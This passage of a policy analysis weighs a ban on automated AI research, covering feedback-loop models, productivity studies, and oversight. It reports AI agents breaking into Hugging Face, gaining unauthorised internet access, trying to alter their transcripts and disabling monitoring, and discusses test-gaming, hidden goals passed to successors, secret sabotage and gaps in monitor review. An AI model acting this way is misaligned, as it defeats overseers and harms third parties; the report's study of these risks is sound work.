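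The spending figures allow a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if labs divide their research budgets efficiently, the middle term equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for the value of better models over more copies of the same model. Older research implies a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 for each index point. By this reference's own arithmetic, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold of about 0.15 at the higher factor, and at the lower factor even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No lab publishes this share, but a lab that still spends heavily on salaries and experiments probably spends less than half its research budget on running AI.

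Labs may also need more chips to benefit from better algorithms. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help little until a lab has enough compute for a larger run, so AI could discover them without making the next model much better. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because labs kept planning larger ones, and that a fixed supply of compute would give researchers reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

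Data could be another bottleneck, since some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Filtering internet text well gives labs a one-time improvement, but they can probably keep producing new practice problems for models, and AI could help write them.

Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. If training has two steps that each use half the compute, an AI system that improves only one of them can at most halve the total. Either limit would make any acceleration temporary.

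The gains may also be concentrated in a few fields. AI improves fastest at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, and these tasks matter most for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will speed up in coding and mathematics well before it does in less well-defined work. If so, a ban would delay much of the progress in those two fields but have less effect on the rest of the economy.

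### Picking the low apples

The strength of the loop also depends on what kind of improvements agents can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot is fast and cheap but reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

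λ × e^(−human work − robot work) + (1 − λ) × e^(−human work)

where each kind of work is the money spent on it multiplied by how quickly it finds apples. Suppose the robot reaches 40% of the apples, and people have already picked half of those at every height. The tree still has 50% of its apples, 20% within the robot's reach and 30% above it. The robot can clear the 20%, but after that a second robot of the same height adds nothing. People then carry on at the same proportional rate as before, so work that would have taken the tree from 50% to 25% now takes it from 30% to 15%.

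In this model, each new generation of AI agents produces a one-off jump in progress and leaves the later growth rate unchanged. The jumps can sustain themselves only if the agents' discoveries make the next generation more capable, and that generation has enough new discoveries within reach. More exactly, each discovery has to bring more than one further discovery within reach.

The evidence from early 2026 fits this picture fairly well. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method devised by people, had alone cut the time by 21%. Two improvements made with the help of AI saved 1.2% and 0.9%, by replacing slow code with faster library functions and by merging two operations. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. It found about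 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

In July 2026 METR tested how much more the agents could achieve on the same kind of task with a larger budget. Their early gains cost little, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human work fell much more slowly. This is probably the best direct evidence that the loop was weak at the time. However, the test covers a single task, and the apple-picking model leaves out AI's help to human researchers, which METR later found was behind most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If new models come out often, the separate jumps could also look like steady, faster growth.

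### Self-amplification that ends

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for an infectious disease. The number is the boost that better AI could give to later research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives testing and other steps on the way into a new model, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if the number is above 1, but its effect fades if the number is below 1.

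In his model, a period of self-amplification can end without any ban. As researchers exhaust one approach, progress gets harder and the reproduction number falls back below 1, where it stays until a breakthrough opens up new possibilities. The period can still leave AI permanently more advanced than it would have been without it.

Even when the number never reaches 1, so that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, feedback can still speed up progress considerably. Burtsev simulated progress towards two thresholds, one for broad competence and a higher one for superintelligence. Without feedback, AI reached them after 24 and 96 years. Weak feedback, below 1 throughout, brought the first forward by 2.7 years and the second by about 22. He chose these settings for illustration, so the years are not forecasts, but the simulation supports the same conclusion as the formula above.

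### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

The strongest evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

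The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which continue along the steeper line, rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. The scores of public models alone could fit that pattern, which is much like what the apple-picking model would predict. A few months of scores cannot show how long the steeper growth will last.

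Self-reported uplift has risen quickly too. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled between the two models, the 15% threshold would require the newer one to be at most about 4.5 index points ahead. People probably overstate such gains, but if they overstated both figures by the same factor, the ratio between them would be unchanged.

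Sceptics have two main objections. The first is that outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that METR itself gave the figure "with substantial uncertainty", and METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could support more than one interpretation. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the second objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's statement about training compute does not fully answer this, since labs also use compute for experiments and for running agents.

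Even if METR is right, a doubling does not show that the loop has passed the threshold, because by the formula above a G of 0.5 would also double growth in the long run, without further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. A proper test would be for a lab to stop adding people and compute and see whether growth kept rising, but no leading lab is likely to try that.

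### How much a ban would slow

If G is 0.1, a ban would remove a tenth of the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency. That would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in research progress, and it would give safety researchers and regulators little extra time. If G is 0.56, a ban would remove more than half of the growth. If G is above 1, growth would keep accelerating without a ban and stay steady with one, so the fraction removed would rise every year. The case for a ban to slow AI progress is therefore much stronger for someone who expects a strong feedback loop. The evidence from Anthropic suggests that a G of 0.1 is too low for that company in late 2026, but it does not establish that G is above 1.

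The effect of a temporary ban would also depend on how it ended. If the apple-picking model is right and labs kept training more capable models during the ban, a backlog of improvements that AI could make would build up. Lifting the ban would let agents make them all at once. A lawmaker who wanted to avoid sudden jumps in progress would have to lift it in stages.

In Burtsev's model, the effect of a partial limit depends on which part of the loop it acts on. A rule that made labs reject more of AI's contributions would lower the reproduction number and could bring it below 1, at which point the loop would no longer be self-amplifying. A rule that only added a waiting period would make each round of improvement take longer but leave the number unchanged, so a self-amplifying loop would remain self-amplifying.

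The effect of a rule also depends on how many labs it covers. Suppose each of three labs has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work, and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two through published research, software and staff who change jobs. None could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. If one lab left the network completely, the other two would have 0.85. The drop would be smaller if that lab stopped using AI but kept publishing ideas that the others could use.

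Even a perfect ban would not stop AI progress, because it would not limit training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth continued, and people working without AI kept tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, the calibration above implies that models would still gain 16 to 18 index points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart.

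## The arguments from human control, and the replies

Several arguments for limiting automated AI research do not depend on a strong feedback loop. Even if AI progress never became self-sustaining, people could lose the ability to check or stop what AI systems do inside a lab.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent case for concern in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warning that automated AI development could move faster than society can adapt, weaken human oversight and erode checks on power. The paper came out on 28 September, and its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Those who work for AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

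Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, look more closely at how labs work in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They think people could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. Neither paper proposes a full ban, so anyone who uses these arguments to support one also has to show that milder measures would not be enough.

### Work that people cannot read

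AI agents produce research faster than people can read it, and mistakes or misconduct in unread work may go unnoticed until they do harm. Limiting agents could keep the amount of work small enough for people to check.

At present, safety reviewers read very little of what AI agents produce. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts (records of an agent's session). From that rate, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that agents on the company's most-used platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 of those reach a person, which is at most one in a million. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions went to a person for review.

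Reviewers who chose those 50 transcripts at random would almost never find rare misconduct. If one transcript in a million showed sabotage, a weekly sample of 50 would include such a transcript about once every 20,000 weeks. Reviewers therefore depend on AI monitors to select transcripts for them, and the monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents. Neither company has published a test of how well its human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

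Agents may also tamper with the records that human reviewers rely on. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests and meant them to work in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated, gained internet access without authorisation and, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter their own transcripts. If they had succeeded, reviewers would have been reading a false record, however much time they had.

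Human oversight can also be slow for reasons other than reading speed. In September, an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot without permission. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Giving that reviewer the power to stop the run would have helped more than reducing the number of transcripts.

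The argument also assumes that people have to read work to check it, which is often false. If an agent tries 500 ways to make a program faster, an engineer can ignore the 499 that failed, then time the successful version and test its output. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote, but a computer could check the resulting proof.

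No such test exists for whether a new model is safe or a research direction is wise. A model can score well and still have a flaw that no one thought to test for. The argument is therefore much stronger for limiting agents that choose training data, run safety tests or set research priorities than for limiting agents that speed up code.

Requiring a person's approval for those tasks would not guarantee a real check. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the agents may have had less influence than that. They propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its baggage screeners similarly, by showing them images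 of fictitious weapons.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

A model that helps train its successor can pass on its own flaws. This can happen by accident. For example, if an AI grader gives higher scores to confident answers, the new model may learn to bluff.

The more worrying case is a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It could pass those goals to its successor through the training data it chooses or the scores it awards, then sabotage the tests that would have revealed them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", because each new generation would inherit the unintended goals and be more capable of pursuing them.

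The risk of a hidden goal grows with each generation if models pass their goals on to their successors. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of acquiring a hidden goal that its tests miss. The tenth model then has a 5% chance of having one if models never pass goals on, and a 40% chance if they always do. A ban on AI involvement in training would at best bring the risk back down to 5%, since models can acquire unintended goals even when people do all the work.

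There is good evidence that tests can miss hidden goals. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues also report that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as Hacker-Opus. The evidence that a model could pass hidden goals on to its successor is much weaker. Pistillo and colleagues present the full cycle as an illustration of what could happen, and it depends on a misaligned model being able to control which goals its successor learns.

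### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

The law professor Peter Salib doubts that a model could do this reliably. He argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI system would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor. He uses "fear" to mean only that the system would act as if it were afraid.

His main example is an AI trained to make paper clips. The training rewards paper clips, but because the AI earns the reward by bending metal, it comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a better AI with the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The first AI now has a more capable rival for the same metal.

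Researchers have observed the first part of this in simple systems. One AI learned to collect keys in a virtual world and use them to open chests, and it received rewards only for opening chests. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Salib then asks whether an AI would notice the danger in time. This depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks recognising the risk comes first, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would hold back from improving itself until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any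 say".

If Salib is right, a misaligned model could not reliably pass its goals on to a successor, and the 40% in the calculation above would be too high. However, his argument does not address accidental flaws, and a successor with different unintended goals could be just as dangerous to people.

Salib also acknowledges exceptions to his prediction. People could push AI past human level themselves, or they could do it with narrow tools that are unaware of their own goals. Today's labs are closer to the first exception, since people direct the agents and decide to build the next model. Salib wrote that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, yet much more capable agents now help build their successors when engineers ask them to.

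He also suggests, as a possible safeguard against superintelligence, that AI systems might prevent people from building more capable ones by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. A lab's research agents would then be secretly sabotaging its work, which is one of the things supporters of a limit fear.

### Safety research by AI

A full ban would also stop AI systems from helping to find and fix flaws. Agents already generate test material for new models and analyse the results. In Anthropic's automated alignment study of August 2026, AI-led work mitigated ten alignment failures, which is evidence that AI can do useful safety work. The study does not establish that AI does this work better than people. Twenty-eight human researchers worked on seven of the same failures, but Anthropic did not claim a direct comparison.

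Anthropic's April project did compare them, and the agents did far better than the two researchers. But the agents were working towards a score that people had defined. That success may not extend to hidden goals, since people can't write a reliable score for a problem they haven't noticed.

Safety research is also where an untrustworthy AI agent could do the most damage. It could recommend experiments that waste time, or report that a dangerous model had passed its tests. Labs can reduce this risk by having people repeat the important experiments. A rule that let AI systems do safety research, but required people to reproduce any result that affects a release, would keep much of the benefit. It would slow AI progress less than a ban, because some safety methods also make models more useful.

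Bengio proposes building trustworthy AI before automating research. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he asked companies not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation, and called doing so the "most crazy, dangerous bet". He would not rule this out forever, but before anyone allows it, he wants extremely strong evidence that the system is not deceiving people.

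His alternative, Scientist AI, starts with a model that has no goals of its own. Today's language models learn to predict what a person would write, then to give answers that people rate highly. He believes both stages produce hidden goals. Scientist AI would learn to estimate whether statements are true. Its training data would separate claims that people have made from facts such as measurements and mathematical proofs. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, the model would learn that they hold a false belief.

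A lab could first use Scientist AI to guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent acted, the model would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. Later, the lab could turn the model itself into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely.

Scientist AI may come too late. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but training a frontier-scale version would cost billions. Retraining an existing model would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantees, and he had not yet published the mathematics behind them. A limit on automated research would give his project more time, but a limit that lasted until Scientist AI worked could become permanent if it never did.

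### Agents as insiders

A research agent needs access to a lab's code, data and computers, and sometimes to a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues therefore compare a misaligned agent to an employee who has turned against the company. They quote a METR report from May 2026, which found that the labs' internal agents plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", or copies that run without permission.

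The incidents of 2026 make this hard to dismiss. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents have started other agents with monitoring switched off. Pistillo and colleagues report that internal agents at all the leading AI companies have acted outside the companies' control, including by trying to hack government websites and other companies.

The incidents do not show how often this would happen in ordinary research. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, which probably made a break-in more likely than if they had been tidying up training code. A ban on automated research might not have prevented it, because the agents were taking a test rather than developing AI. To cover such a case, a rule would have to apply to any use of highly capable agents inside a lab.

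Some research doesn't need dangerous access. An agent can tune a small training program without an internet connection or the weights of the lab's best model. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection. This would let useful work continue, but labs would have to test the isolation carefully, since OpenAI wrongly believed in July that its agents were isolated.

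Some opponents of a ban argue that automating AI research under supervision is safer than automating it in secret. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats this automation as inevitable and focuses on how it happens. If it is inevitable, a ban could lead people to hide what they now do openly. A researcher who could not use the company's agents might turn to a coding assistant on a personal account, which the company would not be monitoring. A company at risk of prosecution would also be less likely to publish how much of its research is done by AI.

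This is a good reason to avoid a ban that no one can enforce, but it doesn't show that supervised automation would be safer than an enforced ban. Outsiders can also see less today than the argument implies. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's assessment of Anthropic the most extensive so far, but the company made redactions, and a planned check of how much compute goes to safety work was dropped midway. If supervision is the alternative to a ban, outside inspectors would need the right to see this information whether or not a company agrees.

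### A company that needs fewer people

Frontier AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and some object when they think their employer is taking too much risk, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. A company whose AI agents did most of the research would need far fewer people to cooperate. Its leaders could continue with a dangerous or illegal project even if most of the staff refused to work on it.

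AI systems could do the work of a very large number of researchers, and unlike human employees, they could not resign or speak to a journalist. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a human up to a workday. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI reaches expert level without costing more to run than it does today, and that OpenAI uses none of the computing power to serve customers. But even 1% of the middle estimate would be equivalent to 200,000 researchers.

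Solving alignment would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey people who wanted to seize power. Bengio now thinks extreme concentration of power is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. Chan and colleagues add that governments normally need many people to carry out their orders, and automating important state functions would reduce this check.

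It is less clear how much researchers restrain their employers today. Those signatories asked the government for help, which suggests that they did not think pressure from inside the companies was enough. A company can replace people who object with people who don't. A rule that keeps AI out of research would preserve jobs without protecting anyone who speaks out. Legal protection for whistleblowers would protect dissent more directly.

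A limit could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except one it favoured. But they also say power may stay more evenly spread if other companies catch up quickly, and cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by four months. A four-month gap would be less reassuring if AI did most of the research, since a company could then gain much more in that time than it can now.

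### Time for laws and institutions

Laws, safety standards and defences against new threats often take years to put in place. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, a co-author of Chan's, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the period when the most extreme risks emerge is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". Clark seems to share the worry, writing in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he was "not sure society is ready" for fully automated AI research.

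This would be a problem even if progress did not accelerate. Chan and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every three months since then. Over the two years of a US Congress, AI would become able to complete tasks about 11 times as long at the older rate and 256 times as long at the newer one. A ban that restored the older rate would help lawmakers, but the systems they wrote rules for might still be out of date before the rules took effect.

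How much the extra time would help depends on the threat. AI can speed up both attacks on computer systems and the software that defends them. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Slower AI progress would leave more time to build factories and stockpiles for an outbreak.

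Governments would also have to use that time, and their record so far is poor. More than two and a half years after the Beijing red line, no US bill to limit automated research had become law. A delay might make things worse if lawmakers took it as a sign that the problem had gone away.

Chan and colleagues fear there could soon be much less time. They estimate that, if AI fully automated AI research and nothing else held it back, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimate uses data from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the margin of error is wide enough that progress might slow down instead. They also list other possible limits, such as a shortage of compute for experiments and training runs that take months.

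Because an explosion could move faster than ordinary lawmaking, they want governments to prepare before it starts. Governments would first require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Companies would also report incidents and the role of AI in high-stakes research decisions. Independent inspectors could work inside some labs, as they do at US nuclear power plants, or test models before companies use them internally.

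They also want governments to develop ways to slow down automated research. A company might have to show that it has adequate safety measures before continuing, and officials could prepare ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share information about incidents, negotiate limits on destabilising uses of AI and develop methods to verify them. Governments would also draw up emergency plans and pay for medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks.

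One suggestion from Chan and colleagues is to limit how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Unlike a ban on automated research, this limit would apply whether people or AI systems made the improvements, so no one would have to decide how much of the work was automated. It could also give lawmakers a more predictable amount of time to respond. But Chan and colleagues do not say how large an increase to allow or how to measure it, and a company could evade the limit by hiding its best models or making them do badly on tests.

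## How much faster AI makes AI research

The immediate cost of a full ban depends on how much AI systems now speed up AI research. Published results range from a 52-fold speedup to a slight slowdown, mostly because researchers have measured different things. The 52-fold figure is for how fast a program runs, and the figures are generally smaller for measures closer to a whole lab's progress.

### From one task to one person

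The 52-fold figure comes from Anthropic's test in which Claude speeds up a small training program. It measures how much faster the finished program runs, not how much sooner a researcher gets a result. Engineers have probably already fixed most of the obvious inefficiencies in a lab's own training code, so Claude would find less to improve there.

To learn how much time AI saves a person, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had saved them time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is now mainly useful as evidence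 that people's own estimates of the time AI saves them can be wrong.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. This kind of trial becomes harder to run as the tools improve.

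Surveys are easier to run but rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

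The value of the work AI does is a better guide to the cost of a ban than the time it saves. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart of her data in an hour, when building it by hand would have taken a week. That makes her about 40 times as fast at the task, but without AI she would never have built the chart, and her project would hardly have suffered. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time engineers save with AI-written code as an upper bound.

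Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may not be typical. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

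Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The comparison covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra, less important work. Anthropic still expects the true gain was "somewhat lower".

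Anthropic also gives an example of work that gets done only because AI makes it so much faster. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would almost certainly not have given an engineer four years for this, so without Claude it would have skipped the fixes rather than four years of other work.

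Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, starts instead from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then yields about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight).

The gain in research is close to threefold and hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If it replaces other work badly, researchers would write only as much code as they needed, so an eightfold rise in code implies that coding became more than 20 times as fast and freed a lot of time. If it replaces other work well, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so the same rise implies that coding became only about four times as fast.

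Kwa then lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the gain is about twofold. He settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. He also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances their research, but some may be writing extra code because it has become fun.

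### Teams and finished software

Other people have to check an engineer's extra code and put it to use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how a mid-sized software company coped. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within twelve months, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) each engineer completed.

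The study by He and colleagues covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because early adopters were far more productive even before they used it.

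Output barely changed when the officer set the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer gained experience. The company nearly doubled its output in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. With stricter controls for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the gain was about 1.5-fold. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. Most of the increase came in newer parts of the code, with hardly any in the oldest.

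He and his colleagues consider the result an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment. A frontier lab could exceed it, since it can use its own best models before anyone else.

The extra code also gave reviewers more work. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and they increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review. The share of changes that engineers had to reverse did not rise, so the lighter review had not yet caused obvious damage.

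Human review is also less common in the public code of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, finds that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. For contributors who appeared to run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Ordinary AI-assisted changes got slightly less review than others, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor.

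Some of the speed AI adds may therefore come from skipping checks that human control depends on. A rule requiring people to review all AI-written code would remove that part of the gain, even if it restricted nothing else. Labs could leave more of the checking to AI, but Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

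*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether the extra code written with AI leads to more finished software, using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

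Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. MIT Sloan adds that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the new apps. Apps need users as well as code, and AI had not increased the time people spend on apps.

They attribute the gap between code and releases to the work that people still have to do. They estimate how easily AI effort can replace human effort at 0.25, where zero means not at all. In the usual version of this model, if the two kinds of effort mattered equally at the start, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26%.

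A lab probably turns more of its extra code into results than an app developer does, because it can tell whether a training method works without waiting for customers. Kwa's calculation also implies that extra code is worth more at Anthropic than such a low figure would suggest, although he measures how well code replaces other research work, not how well AI replaces people. Alternatively, much of Anthropic's extra code may be worth little.

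### Whole research projects

As of mid-2026, AI agents could do most of the engineering in a research project but could not reliably do the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's central question and asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on that question, to grade its answer as they would any conference submission. They call this method a shadow evaluation.

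Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for chips, and full web access. Both agents completed all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave the first paper 3 out of 4 for originality, but found that neither paper's conclusions followed from its evidence.

The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They proposed directions similar to those of the original authors, then rejected them after testing them on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also broke explicit rules on paper length. Both stopped with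 hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so more time or money would probably not have helped much.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which might do better.

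Some AI-written papers have passed blind review, where reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. One of three submissions from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop in 2025. But blind review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that pass.

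If the shadow evaluations are typical, a ban in mid-2026 would have lost labs very little research that AI could complete alone, but much more of the work that people and AI do together. This is because a researcher who supplies the judgement can benefit greatly from an agent that handles all the engineering.

### A laboratory as a whole

In April 2026, about a month after its staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic gave a much lower estimate for the company as a whole. The system card for Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, puts the acceleration of overall progress "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and says the gains were mainly in engineering, not research judgement.

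Both estimates could be right, because the staff estimated their own output, while a lab's progress also depends on its chips. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference this explains.

Kwa converts researchers' productivity gains into overall research speed with a rule suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers produce 2.8 times as much with the same compute, the lab's overall speed rises about 1.8-fold. Doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold gain per researcher. The exponents are only plausible guesses, and nobody has measured them inside a lab.

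OpenAI has published much about how its researchers use AI, but no estimate of the overall speedup. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. The median had been close to zero in February, according to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart. Use on that scale suggests that the company finds the agents useful, but does not show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

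Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month on record. The company's supply of compute had grown considerably too, which could explain part of the increase. Agents seem to have removed some delays. Researchers were asking for less technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. OpenAI still expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because other bottlenecks remain.

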